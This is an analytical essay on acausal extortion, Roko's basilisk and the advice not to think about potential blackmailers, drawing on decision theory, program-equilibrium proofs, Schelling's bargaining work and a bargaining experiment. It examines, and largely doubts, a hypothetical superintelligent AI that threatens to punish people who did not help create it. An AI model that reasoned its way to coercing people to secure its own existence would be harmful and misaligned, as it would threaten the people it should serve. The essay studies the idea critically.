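# Declining to think about potential blackmailers as a defense against acausal extortion

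## Acausal extortion and the advice not to think about it

Acausal extortion is a threat that reaches its victim without any message or physical contact. The victim predicts that some other agent, the extorter, would punish a refusal, and gives in because of that prediction. The extorter may live in the future, be too far away to send a signal, or be merely hypothetical. The extorter, in turn, relies on predicting how the victim will respond. One proposed defense is to decline to think about possible extorters in any detail, on the theory that nobody gains by threatening a person who has never worked out what the threat would be.

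The advice goes back to a July 2010 quarrel on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence. The thought experiment that started the quarrel had little support there, but the advice covers a much wider class of cases, where its merits are harder to judge.

### How a prediction can take the place of a message

A comment under *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, a forum post about voting, recycling and dieting, describes an everyday case from politics. If companies of a certain kind reliably book friendly senators for well-paid speeches later on, a senator who has noticed this can vote the way such a company wants and expect the fee, without the company ever offering a bribe. The same reasoning applies to penalties. If the company reliably funds a rival's campaign whenever a senator crosses it, a senator who foresees this faces a threat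 even though nobody sent one.

Another commenter objected that the senators' case is still causal, because the senator hopes to bring about a better future by voting a certain way. That seems right, since the company sees the vote before it pays, and the senator learned how companies behave by watching them. The case supports only the narrow point that the senator's own forecast took the place of a message. The pure form of the idea removes the remaining causal links too, because neither side ever observes the other and each has only its forecast.

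Acausal trade is the cooperative version of acausal extortion. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls it a speculative form of cooperation. "Speculative" is a fair description, since agents who cannot observe each other could hardly confirm that a trade had taken place.

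A toy example from the LessWrong page has two programs, one whose goal requires time and one whose goal requires space. Either may end up running in a universe rich in the resource that only the other can use. Suppose a program produces 10 units toward its own goal in a universe that suits it, but in the wrong universe can produce either 1 unit toward its own goal or 10 toward the other's. If each universe is equally likely and both programs pursue only their own goals, each goal gets 5.5 units on average. If each program serves the other's goal whenever it is in the wrong universe, each goal gets 10.

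Each program keeps its side of the bargain, even without enforcement, reputation or retaliation, because the other bases its decision on a forecast of what the first will do. A good forecaster would also foresee a plan to cheat at the last moment. So the agents must be able to predict each other well, and the weaker one must have something worth offering.

Acausal extortion works the same way, but with a penalty in place of the favor. A forum user's question, *Is acausal extortion possible?*, describes it as one agent using a negative incentive to influence another. LessWrong's account of the 2010 episode illustrates it with Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice has his complete source code. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If Alice is certain that someone will one day run Bob, knowing the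 code seems to be enough to make her pay.

A successful trade leaves both parties better off than if neither had thought about the other. But when Bob extorts Alice, she would have been better off never reading his code, which is the basis for the advice not to look.

### Three theories of choice

Whether such influence is possible depends on how the agents make decisions, which philosophers disagree about. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players who cannot communicate get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that the players are psychological twins who know they think alike.

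An agent who follows causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a player has no contact with the twin and so cannot affect the twin's choice. In the dollar version, defecting pays $5 more if the twin cooperates and $1 more if the twin defects, so the causal agent defects. Such an agent sees no reason to do favors for someone it cannot reach, and it cannot extort anyone acausally. By the time Bob exists, Alice has already paid or not paid. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't punish her, because doing so would achieve nothing, and Alice can see this from his code.

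Evidential decision theory lets an agent count its own act as evidence about what the twin will do. If the twin makes the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars on average and defecting is worth *p* + 15(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth more when *p* exceeds 5/8. Correlation is therefore enough to make a distant agent's behavior relevant to one's choice, even without a causal link. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that cooperation here is only a sign of a good outcome and does not cause it.

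Under both theories, an agent picks the best act given everything it has learned so far. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an agent instead picks the best policy, a rule that specifies what it does for every observation it might make. It judges policies by its starting beliefs and keeps following the one it picked even after it learns more.

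LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of a woman who has vowed to hunt down and beat a man if he steals from her. He steals something small. A causal agent would let it go, because revenge would now only add to her losses. An updateless agent would consider whether the vow was worth having in the first place. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and that a vow she is sure to keep lowers the chance of theft from 90% to 5%. Her expected loss is 3 with the vow and 9 without it, so she keeps it, even in the 5% of cases where she must take revenge at a loss.

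An updateless extorter could have a reason to carry out a punishment that no longer achieves anything, and an updateless victim could have a reason to refuse even when the punishment is certain to follow, if being the kind of agent who refuses prevents most threats. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says such theories resist "simple forms of blackmail". According to LessWrong's more guarded account of the 2010 episode, nobody had formally demonstrated that agents of this general type give in to blackmail, but nobody had formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail either.

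### Roko's post and Yudkowsky's reply

The user Roko combined these ideas in July 2010 in an argument about a benevolent superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had suggested that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He had also proposed timeless decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory and under which agents can cooperate without contact.

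Roko reasoned that an AI with this goal would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about this argument would be the most likely targets, because they had the best chance of simulating the AI in their heads. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it was supposed to put a person in danger.

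Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Later retellings often described his argument as a plea for donations, and Rob Bensinger corrected this mistake in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015). When another user remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko answered that he sided with the mob. Most commenters rejected the argument because they saw no reason for an AI that already existed to spend resources on punishing people for their past choices.

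Yudkowsky replied angrily in the same thread, partly in capital letters. He gave three pieces of advice that later readers have tended to treat as one.

- Do not model the blackmailer. People should not think about distant blackmailers "in sufficient detail", because in Yudkowsky's view only such thinking gives a blackmailer a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try had the necessary detail, and he was not sure that he had it himself.
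- Ignore all blackmail. Yudkowsky saw an "obvious equilibrium" in which an agent takes part in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and disregards every attempt at extortion.
- Leave any worthwhile trade to a future AI that people can trust. He thought that such an AI would probably also cancel out whatever real blackmail had led anyone to do, so that blackmailers would have nothing to gain.

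The first two fit together less well than the reply suggests. Yudkowsky offered the advice not to think about blackmail as a stopgap until someone had developed timeless decision theory enough to prove that ignoring blackmail is an equilibrium. But if an agent ignores all blackmail and extorters can predict this, they gain nothing by threatening it, however well it understands the threat, and it is hard to see what not thinking adds. The advice would matter most to an agent that is unsure it could refuse.

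In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that, as far as he knew, the scenario does not work. He listed several obstacles, including that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed even on purpose. In another Reddit statement, which Bensinger had quoted by October 2015, Yudkowsky explained his 2010 outburst. He had never believed that Roko was right about an AI built on humanity's extrapolated wishes, but he saw the post as one example of an "entire class of similar scenarios and variants" and feared that some unknown variant might survive the objections. He thought none of them could do a reader any good, so he deleted the post and banned the topic without asking how plausible Roko's scenario was.

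Refuting the basilisk does not settle whether the advice is sound if the advice concerns a class of scenarios. The advice needs a general argument that modeling an extorter can give it a motive it would otherwise lack. It also has to apply to agents that can model an extorter, and people probably can't. The user Raemon, in *worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), argues that a human vaguely imagining a future AI is not simulating one. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain to strike a specific conditional deal with such an AI. A commenter on the post agreed about humans but was "pretty worried" about the time after advanced AI arrives, when the reassurance would no longer apply.

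### Four kinds of restraint

"Don't think about it" can mean several things, and an agent can do one without the others. The example of the senator who faces a vengeful company helps distinguish them.

She may never have heard that companies punish senators. This is ignorance of the idea itself, and it mostly depends on other people keeping quiet. The discussion ban on LessWrong was an attempt to preserve this kind of ignorance.

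Or she may know that some companies do this, but never work out what this company would do about this vote. In that case she is declining to model the company. She has the general idea of an extorter, but doesn't work out what it wants, what it would do to her, or how its conduct would depend on hers. Yudkowsky's phrase "in sufficient detail" suggests this kind of restraint, but doesn't specify how much detail is too much.

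She may instead read the company's entire file and then vote by a rule she settled on before she opened it. Her vote may still depend on what the file contains, but nothing she reads there leads her to change the rule. An updateless agent behaves this way. An updateless senator still yields to certain threats if yielding to them looked best before she opened the file.

Finally, she may have a refusal policy, meaning a settled disposition not to comply with threats, whatever she has read and whenever she made up her mind. This does not require any particular decision theory, since stubbornness would be enough. LessWrong's account of the 2010 episode recommends something close to this, a credible commitment made in advance never to give in, as the best general-purpose response to blackmail. An agent known to have made that commitment is less likely to be threatened.

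Anyone who asks whether to avoid the subject has already heard of it, so they can no longer rely on ignorance of the idea. It is an open question whether declining to model potential extorters protects an agent at all, and whether it adds anything for an agent who already decides by a rule fixed in advance or already refuses every threat. An acausal threat works through the target's forecast of what the extorter would do, and declining to model is meant to remove that forecast. A refusal policy leaves the forecast in place but removes the extorter's reward.

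## How a victim's thinking could give an extorter a motive

Punishing a refusal uses some of the extorter's resources and can't change the refusal, which has already happened. If the victim's own thinking makes the punishment worthwhile, the victim's thoughts must be connected in some way to the extorter's reasons. We can trace that connection in a simple case where Alice acts now and Bob, whose program she has read, will exist only later.

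### Alice and Bob, step by step

Bob's program takes one input, whether Alice left him the money. She can work out what it does in each case and compare the outcomes of paying and refusing. This isn't circular, because the program only has to check the account. The difficulty is explaining why the program would contain an instruction to punish her at all.

If Bob, the extorter, reasons causally, he has no reason to punish his victim, Alice, for refusing to pay, since punishing her can't change what she did. Even if she models him perfectly, she can keep her money without being harmed.

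Now suppose Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory. According to LessWrong, if Alice models Bob accurately, she has, in effect, a copy of his program in her head, and Bob can recognize this. Whatever his program does when the account is empty, the copy already did while Alice was deciding whether to pay. Bob therefore looks for the rule for empty accounts that goes with the best overall result. If his rule is to punish, Alice will have foreseen the punishment and probably paid.

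The threat works only if Bob sticks to the rule he would have chosen before he looked at the account. Caring about correlation is not enough. If Bob follows evidential decision theory and has already seen that the account is empty, punishing Alice is no evidence that she paid, so he doesn't punish her.

Alice might instead never open her copy of Bob's program, or skim it and come away with only a vague sense that Bob is vengeful. Either way, her decision would have been the same whatever the program contained, so the instruction to punish her can only leave Bob worse off. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's 2010 claim that only a victim's detailed thinking gives a blackmailer a motive to follow through.

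Bob also needs some reason to believe that Alice has the copy and would act on it. He would not have that reason if Alice had a settled policy of refusing.

### When a commitment pays

A small model, invented for illustration along with its numbers, makes the condition exact. Let *G* be what the extorter gains if the victim complies, and *c* what it loses by punishing a refusal. The victim complies with probability *a* if the extorter truly commits itself to punishing refusals, and with probability *b* if it does not.

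An extorter that commits itself expects to gain *aG* from compliance and to spend (1 − *a*)*c* on punishing refusals. An extorter that does not commit itself expects *bG* and spends nothing. Commitment therefore pays only if

(*a* − *b*)*G* > (1 − *a*)*c*.

The left side is the extra compliance a real commitment brings, and the right side is the expected loss from honoring it. The table uses *G* = 100 and *c* = 5.

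| State of the victim | *a* | *b* | Extorter's payoff with a real commitment | Payoff without one | Net gain from committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 26.5 | 5 | +21.5 |
| Vague picture | 0.3 | 0.3 | 26.5 | 30 | −3.5 |
| No thought at all | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

A victim with an accurate model of the extorter and a victim with only a vague picture are equally likely to give in to a real commitment. But the victim with the accurate model can usually tell when the commitment isn't real, so the extorter has to actually make it. The victim with the vague picture can't tell, so the extorter does better by not committing, since this victim is just as likely to give in either way.

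The extorter's motive depends on whether the victim's compliance tracks the extorter's real policy. Yudkowsky's warning seems to make sense only if this is what "sufficient detail" means. Hours of worry and vivid images don't count toward it. A commenter under *worrying less about acausal extortion* had thought about such threats for about ten months and feared having gone into too much detail, after imagining an AI, an alien or a human and some of its traits "in a kind of general way". By this test, those months added no relevant detail if the commenter would have imagined the same things whether or not the agent would follow through. But a minute spent reading a short program could be enough.

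A vague picture still does harm, because in the example this victim pays 30% of the time to an extorter that was never going to do anything. A commenter under *Is acausal extortion possible?* wrote that, at our current level of knowledge, anyone who gives in is "merely a testament to the power of human imagination". Thinking vaguely removes the motive to punish, but only refusing, or not thinking about the matter at all, also avoids the payment.

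How much detail is enough depends on the stakes. With the numbers above, *a* only has to exceed *b* by more than 3.5 percentage points, so a victim who gives in to real commitments 30% of the time and to empty ones 26% of the time makes commitment barely worthwhile. If the extorter lost 50 instead of 5 by punishing, commitment would not be worthwhile at *a* = 0.3, even if the victim never gave in to an empty threat. If the victim always gave in to real commitments, the extorter would never have to punish anyone, so any gap would make commitment worthwhile.

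To know how much detail about an extorter is safe to consider, a victim would need some idea of what the extorter stands to gain and what it would lose by punishing. Working that out requires modeling the extorter, which the defense is meant to avoid. A cautious victim would therefore stop well short of the limit.

### Why an extorter would rather bluff

In a 2014 statement reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky gave people's lack of knowledge as only one of the obstacles to such extortion. He called the extorter's lack of any incentive to follow through on its threat the "most blatant" obstacle, but he did not consider it conclusive, because most theories that allow strangers to cooperate rationally in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on it.

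The obstacle most relevant to the defense is that an extorter would prefer to bluff. Yudkowsky compared its position to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player's ideal outcome is for the other to cooperate, expecting cooperation in return, and then be betrayed. Similarly, an extorter would prefer that the victim believe in the punishment without its using any resources to carry it out. The victim can rule out a bluff only by knowing a great deal about the extorter. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would try so hard to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

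In the invented example, the extorter's highest payoff in the table is 30, which comes from bluffing a victim who has only a vague picture. The extorter would therefore like every victim to have a vague picture. Making a real commitment is worthwhile only because some victims are good at spotting bluffs.

Ordinary extortionists can also make their threats credible by building a reputation. A gang can burn down one shop so that the next shopkeeper sees it. In a purely acausal case, nobody who still has to decide can see the punishment, so the threat's credibility has to come entirely from what victims can work out in advance.

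A commenter under *worrying less about acausal extortion* questioned this obstacle, arguing that an AI might expect torture to raise the probability of compliance slightly, and that if compliance helps bring the AI into existence, even a slight increase might make the torture worthwhile. The commenter is right that the increase can be small, as the 3.5-point threshold shows. But if the victim would be equally frightened whether or not the punishment later happened, carrying it out would not raise compliance. The objection assumes that the victim's expectation depends on whether the AI will really punish, which the bluffing problem puts in doubt.

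Yudkowsky was somewhat reluctant to describe these obstacles because doing so might help someone find a way around them. He withheld others, so readers can't evaluate those. The bluffing argument seems strong on its own when the victim can't inspect the extorter. It doesn't help Alice, because she can check whether Bob's program contains the instruction to punish her.

### Arguments in place of simulations

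The copy of Bob in Alice's head might not be a simulation. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) argues that acausal dealings would mostly not work through civilization A simulating civilization B, which is simulating A, and so on. He thinks A and B would do better to write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which take far less computation and don't have to nest forever. If simulation were the only way to model an extorter, declining to do so would be fairly easy, since nobody simulates a superintelligence by accident.

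Game theorists study a simplified version of the problem in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed Caspar Oesterheld, who works on such games at Carnegie Mellon University. An obvious program for the prisoner's dilemma runs the opponent's program and copies its move, but when two such programs meet, they simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's fix is to have the program cooperate with some small probability ε without running the opponent, and otherwise run the opponent and copy it. Eventually one of the nested copies cooperates without running another, and each program above it copies that move. Simulation can therefore work, but it takes about 100 rounds on average if ε is 1%, and more if ε is smaller.

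The alternative is a program that looks for a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, the other one will too", and cooperates if it finds one. The proof is trivial when the other program is an exact copy, and it still works if the other programmer has changed the spacing or reordered the instructions. Critch (2016) extended a related method, based on Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to agents with limited resources. Agents using this method can cooperate regardless of how the other is built, whereas earlier schemes required the two programs to be identical.

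Critch's favorite example of an argument that avoids the endless loop is a lemma by James Payor. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □*x* mean that the group can prove *x*. The lemma is that if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then *x* is provable too. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) calls a group trustworthy if proving that it will cooperate would lead it to cooperate, and assumes that the group cooperates once it has proved itself trustworthy.

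A group is trustworthy in this sense if proving that it will cooperate leads it to cooperate. A group that cooperates is trivially trustworthy, so a group that can prove it will cooperate can also prove that it is trustworthy. By the assumption, it then cooperates. This argument proves that the group is trustworthy, so by the assumption the group cooperates. No member has to run another member's program. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023), Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

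The two methods can also be mixed. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said he was "pretty sure" that his simulating program and a proof-seeking program would cooperate. The proof-seeking program cooperates because it can prove that the simulator will match its cooperation, and the simulator then does so. An agent that never simulates anyone can therefore still make a deal with one that does.

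### Whether a short argument can carry a threat

Payor's lemma applies to cooperation that the whole group is willing to join. It doesn't force a victim to comply unwillingly, because its central assumption fails for that victim. A commenter under Demski's *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025) makes the same point about proof-based reasoning in general, saying that being disposed to bring about an outcome because one believes it will happen makes sense for good outcomes but is "harmful fatalism" for bad ones.

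An extorter needs the victim to find out whether its threat is real, but not to share a goal with it. The victim can find out by proof as well as by simulation. Suppose Bob's program has ten million lines, but one short passage determines what he does when the account is empty, and nothing elsewhere can override it. Alice can then prove what Bob would do without running the rest. By complying with a real threat and ignoring a fake one, she gives Bob the same motive as if she had simulated him in full.

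So if Critch is right, an agent that declines to simulate potential blackmailers could still give them a motive. It would also have to avoid reasoning about them, which is harder to keep up. An agent can hardly run an enormous simulation without noticing, but it might come across a short argument while thinking about something else. Raemon's point that a specific deal with an AI would take a planet-sized brain is also less reassuring, because it was about how much computation simulation takes.

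The 2026 LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which readers voted down to −8, extends this argument much further. It proposes that people and a future AI might both consider the simple question of whether the AI would benefit from torturing those who decided not to help create it. The shared argument would link their decisions without detailed modeling. As evidence, the post cites the many people who remain deeply disturbed by the idea even after reading the rebuttals.

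Distress is weak evidence for this. People can follow all of that argument without learning whether any AI will punish anyone, and they would be just as disturbed if none ever did. Their fear raises *b* as well as *a*, which gives an extorter a reason to bluff. A short argument is dangerous only if it would reach a different conclusion about an extorter that was bluffing. Alice's proof meets this condition because she has the relevant lines of code.

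Critch considers one-on-one deals inefficient and expects distant civilizations to reason instead about which values and norms many others would accept. He thinks one likely norm is respect for boundaries, which means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing one. Extortion would presumably violate this norm. He believes that no powerful information hazard about acausal trade survives careful reasoning, and that some people have been harmed by dwelling on worst-case trades. If he is right, frightened people would do better to think about the subject more broadly than to stop halfway.

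The case for these norms is weaker than the case for proofs. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch postpones his full argument for why boundaries matter so much, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. A reviewer of the post found little compelling mathematics behind the idea of boundaries. The reviewer also pointed out that powerful agents have less to fear from others, and that humans might not be advanced enough for the norms to protect them. The norms may therefore offer little reassurance to people who fear extortion.

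Reasoning about norms, at least, looks safe. Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) asks what answer a vast range of civilizations would give to a moral question if each were trying to give the most common answer. He compares this to strangers who have to meet in Paris without arranging a place and will probably all go to the Eiffel Tower. The exercise doesn't require assuming that any particular civilization exists, and Critch describes it as working "without fear or worship". This kind of thinking doesn't tell anyone whether a given extorter would follow through, so it shouldn't give an extorter a motive.

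### The reply that people can do neither

Even if some agents could use short proofs to threaten each other, people may be unable to take part. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* presents Critch's view as unsettled and mentions that superintelligences might use neither proofs nor simulations. Raemon expects that humans probably can't take part in such dealings at all yet, and compares humans to a child in a room full of adults.

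Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but wonders what programs one could prove things about in practice. Proving things about people is even harder. He told Filan that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but he has no source code to read and can't run the person. A future AI's program doesn't exist yet, so nobody today can be in Alice's position either. The commenter under *Is acausal extortion possible?* adds that, for extorters in other possible worlds, we don't know whether those worlds exist, let alone what happens in them.

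Strict proof may be too strong a requirement, though. Filan reads the work on proofs as a model of agents that simply have good beliefs about each other. Oesterheld agreed but warned that the mathematics is some distance from how things would work in practice. This matters because cooperation based on Löb's theorem works poorly under uncertainty. Demski explains that a small difference in the logical systems two agents use can determine whether it succeeds, even when both agents trust both systems. He thought Payor's lemma looked more promising for agents that reason with probabilities but had not yet worked out a decision procedure from it. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* was "very much unconvinced" that proofs were the right model at all, since searching for them is intractable and the known results hardly go beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

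The better reason to think people can do neither is that their guesses about particular future AIs don't seem to correlate with those AIs' real policies at all. Someone who reasons that a superintelligence would want to exist, and so might punish those who didn't help, would reason the same way about one that never punished anybody. People's inability to write formal proofs is a weaker reason, because when punishing takes few resources, a guess that correlates only slightly with the truth could be enough to give an extorter a motive.

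This reason applies less well to institutions, and it may not apply to AI systems that can inspect each other. Oesterheld notes that governments have written laws and constitutions that others can read, and he compares a rule such as "We don't negotiate with terrorists" to a line in a country's source code. He also imagines a charity that uses an AI system to choose its donations and publishes the system's code, so that anyone dealing with the charity could read or run it. If two such systems dealt with each other, one could really be in Alice's position, and the other could check whether threatening it would be worthwhile.

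## When being known to be ignorant helps in a conflict

Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied how a target can defeat a threat by not receiving it, mostly in cases where the threat is sent as a message. An acausal threat has no message to block, but the incentives are much the same. In both cases, ignorance tends to help only if the other side knows about it.

### Threats that never arrive

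In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) points out that an extortionist must be able to tell the victim what the alternatives are. A parent's threat to give a child "something to cry about" fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. Nobody can intimidate a witness into giving false testimony if the witness is in custody and can't receive instructions on what to say. Schelling adds that this is true even if the witness could guess that a punishment awaits.

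The victim of an acausal threat has to work out both the penalty and the demand. Like the witness, someone who fears a vengeful superintelligence but has no idea what would satisfy it can't comply even if she wants to.

It also matters whether the threatener knows that the threat can't get through. A mob that wrongly believes the soldiers facing it have understood its threats may carry them out, which hurts both sides. Schelling therefore recommends soldiers who are strangers to the area and who keep moving, catch no one's eye and don't blush at jeers. He mentions the state troops who put down the 1943 Detroit race riot after the local police had failed, though the troops may have succeeded for other reasons.

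*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) adds that a person who can't be reached may deter a threat even if everyone can see that they are avoiding threats on purpose. For example, a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. But being away doesn't help once a messenger is on the way with a threat that the sender is already bound to carry out. Schelling suspects that "genuine ignorance" may work best of all because it is more convincing than a pretense, though both sides lose if it fails to convince the threatener.

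The point about obvious avoidance matters here because anyone who follows the advice not to think about extorters does so on purpose. An extorter that cares only about results has no reason to mind that the ignorance is deliberate, since the victim's motive for not looking doesn't affect whether a threat would change what she does.

Another of Schelling's examples, the secret ballot, protects people in a different way. The voter may understand the threat, but she can't prove how she voted. Any punishment would be unrelated to her actual vote, so threatening her is pointless. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because if she were free to show her ballot, she could be forced to show it. This protection would fail against an extorter that predicts its victims well, because it could forecast the vote without seeing the ballot. An acausal victim therefore can't hide her answer, though she can still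 hope to keep the threat from reaching her.

### Why information can hurt a player

Free information never hurts a lone decision maker who simply maximizes her expected payoff. Suppose a walker gets 6 if she carries an umbrella, whatever the weather. Without one she gets 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If rain is as likely as not, her best choice without a forecast is the umbrella, for 6. With a perfect forecast she carries it only on wet days and averages 8. In general, if state *s* has probability *p*(*s*) and act *a* pays *u*(*a*, *s*), learning the state is worth

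Σ *p*(*s*) max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, *s*) − max*ₐ* Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Information can't have negative value to a person if her learning it doesn't change the probabilities of the events she faces, because she can still do whatever she would have done without it. Reading a weather forecast, for example, doesn't make rain more likely. In a conflict, however, an opponent who knows what she will find out may behave differently because of it.

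Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 coins to divide. Bob writes down how many he wants, then Alice writes down how many she wants. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

If Bob knows that Alice will see his demand before making hers, he can ask for 9. Her best reply is to ask for 1, since asking for more would leave her with nothing. If Bob knows that Alice won't see his demand, he has to guess hers. If each expects the other to ask for 5, neither can gain by asking for a different amount, so an even split is an equilibrium. A split of 9 for Bob and 1 for Alice is still an equilibrium when she can't see his demand. Her ignorance therefore makes the even split possible, but the players also need some reason to expect it, such as its obvious fairness.

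Bob's belief about whether Alice looks may also be wrong.

| What Alice does | What Bob believes | Bob's demand | Alice's demand | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | She looks | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Doesn't look | She doesn't look | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't look | She looks | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks | She doesn't look | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If Bob believes Alice looks, she gets 1 by looking and 0 by not looking. If he believes she doesn't, she gets 5 either way, though looking would help her if he asked for a different amount. So whatever Bob believes, Alice does at least as well by looking. She benefits from Bob believing she is ignorant, but actually being ignorant never helps her and may leave her worse off.

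*The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) turns this into a general objection to the claim that information can hurt a player. The usual examples compare two games, one in which everybody knows that the player is informed and one in which everybody knows that she isn't. Neyman argues that the comparison should be made within a single larger game, where the other players are uncertain about the situation. In that game, a player can't end up worse off when her information improves and the other players' information stays the same. This result doesn't help Alice when Bob can tell whether she looks, because his information then changes too.

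An outsider can exploit the same effect. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) examines which outcomes a "maven", a non-player who knows something relevant to the game, can bring about by choosing what to tell the players. An outsider who publicly promises to show Bob's demand to Alice costs her 4 coins without taking anything from her. She would pay up to 4 coins for the outsider's silence, as long as Bob knew about the deal. Someone who publishes an extorter's source code could similarly harm the people they meant to inform.

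In some games, extra information benefits every player. Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify a class of such games, roughly those where a single outcome is best for all the players. Extortion is not in this class, because the extorter wants the payment and the victim wants to keep it.

### What an extorter has to know about its victim

Alice's ignorance protects her only if Bob responds to incentives and knows about it before he commits himself. If Bob demands 9 out of habit, they will both get nothing, however openly Alice covers her eyes.

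Alice can't announce anything to an acausal extorter, but one that can predict whether she would pay can probably also predict whether she would look. If so, its beliefs match the facts, which rules out the last two rows of the table. Alice then chooses between looking, which gets her 1, and not looking, which gets her 5. Against an extorter that predicts this well, unannounced ignorance works as well as public ignorance.

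Schelling noticed that no player can convincingly promise to forget something. Prediction also gets around this difficulty, because a good predictor doesn't need a promise. Other players might manage without prediction if the forgetful party is a computer program. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that AI agents might gain a strategic advantage by choosing not to store new data. They regard games between agents that control their own memories as important and understudied, partly because it isn't clear which notion of equilibrium should apply.

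The condition can fail in several ways, most simply because the extorter's predictions are too coarse to tell informed victims from ignorant ones. In the invented figures from the earlier table on commitment, the extorter gains 100 from compliance and loses 5 by carrying out a punishment. Suppose some victims have an accurate model of the extorter and the rest have never thought about it, but it must treat them all alike. Committing to punish refusals gains it 21.5 for each informed victim and loses it 5 for each of the others, so it gains overall if informed victims make up more than 5/26.5 of the total, or about 19%. It would then punish even people who had never heard of it, so an ignorant person's safety can depend on how many other people have an accurate model of it.

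An extorter may also commit itself before considering whether its victims would think about it. In Schelling's example, a messenger is on the road, so "too late" refers to ordinary time. Two agents that only reason about each other have no shared clock, so one effectively commits first if it settles its policy without first taking the other's into account. If both try to do this, they are in a commitment race.

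The extorter may also be indifferent to results. Schelling remarks that people use thugs and sadists to collect extortion because they will carry out punishments their employers would find unprofitable. This makes the threat more believable to a victim who understands it. But a punisher who enjoys the work has no reason to spare a victim who never understood the threat. An extorter that builds such an agent would have to instruct it to leave ignorant people alone, and could no longer correct a mistake about who was ignorant.

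Finally, an extorter might threaten to punish people for refusing to think about it. This would be worthwhile only if the threat persuaded some of them to think about it. A person who knows only that extorters might exist can imagine one with this rule, but she can just as easily imagine one with the opposite rule. The threat therefore faces the same obstacle as the original one, unless she has already thought about this extorter in enough detail to learn which rule it follows.

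### Whether people choose not to look

Even in the demand game, it takes some thought to see why anyone would refuse free information. In *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010), Poulsen and Roos tested whether people work this out. A longer working-paper version, *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), reports the design and figures in detail.

The experiment had 254 participants, recruited at the University of Copenhagen in 2006. In each round, a proposer and a responder each demanded a share of 100 points, worth about $3.60, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds but changed partners at random. In one version, the responder first chose whether to see the proposer's demand, and the proposer learned of this choice before making the demand. In a second version, the responder made the same choice but the proposer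 did not learn of it. In a third, the responder chose whether to see the demand only after the proposer had made it, and in a fourth, the responder always saw the demand.

When proposers learned of the responder's choice, the share of responders who chose not to look rose from under 40% at first to more than 85% by the end. When the choice was hidden from proposers, the share averaged 18% and settled at around 10%. When responders chose after the proposer had made a demand, it averaged 11%. Responders who had earned more from not looking in earlier rounds were more likely to do it again, which suggests that they were learning from experience.

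Responders' average earnings, in points, follow the pattern in the theory for the first two versions.

| | Proposer learns of the choice | Choice is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Responder doesn't look | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| Responder looks | 31.2 | 33.7 |

When proposers knew that the responder was blind, they asked for exactly 50 points in 343 of 382 cases. When blindness was hidden, proposers asked for about 60 on average and blind responders for 49, so their demands were often incompatible. Participants chose whether to look, so the people in the different conditions may not be comparable, and the 21.4 figure is based on only about 60 decisions. Still, given the rules of the game, it is hard to see how hidden blindness could have earned responders more than known blindness.

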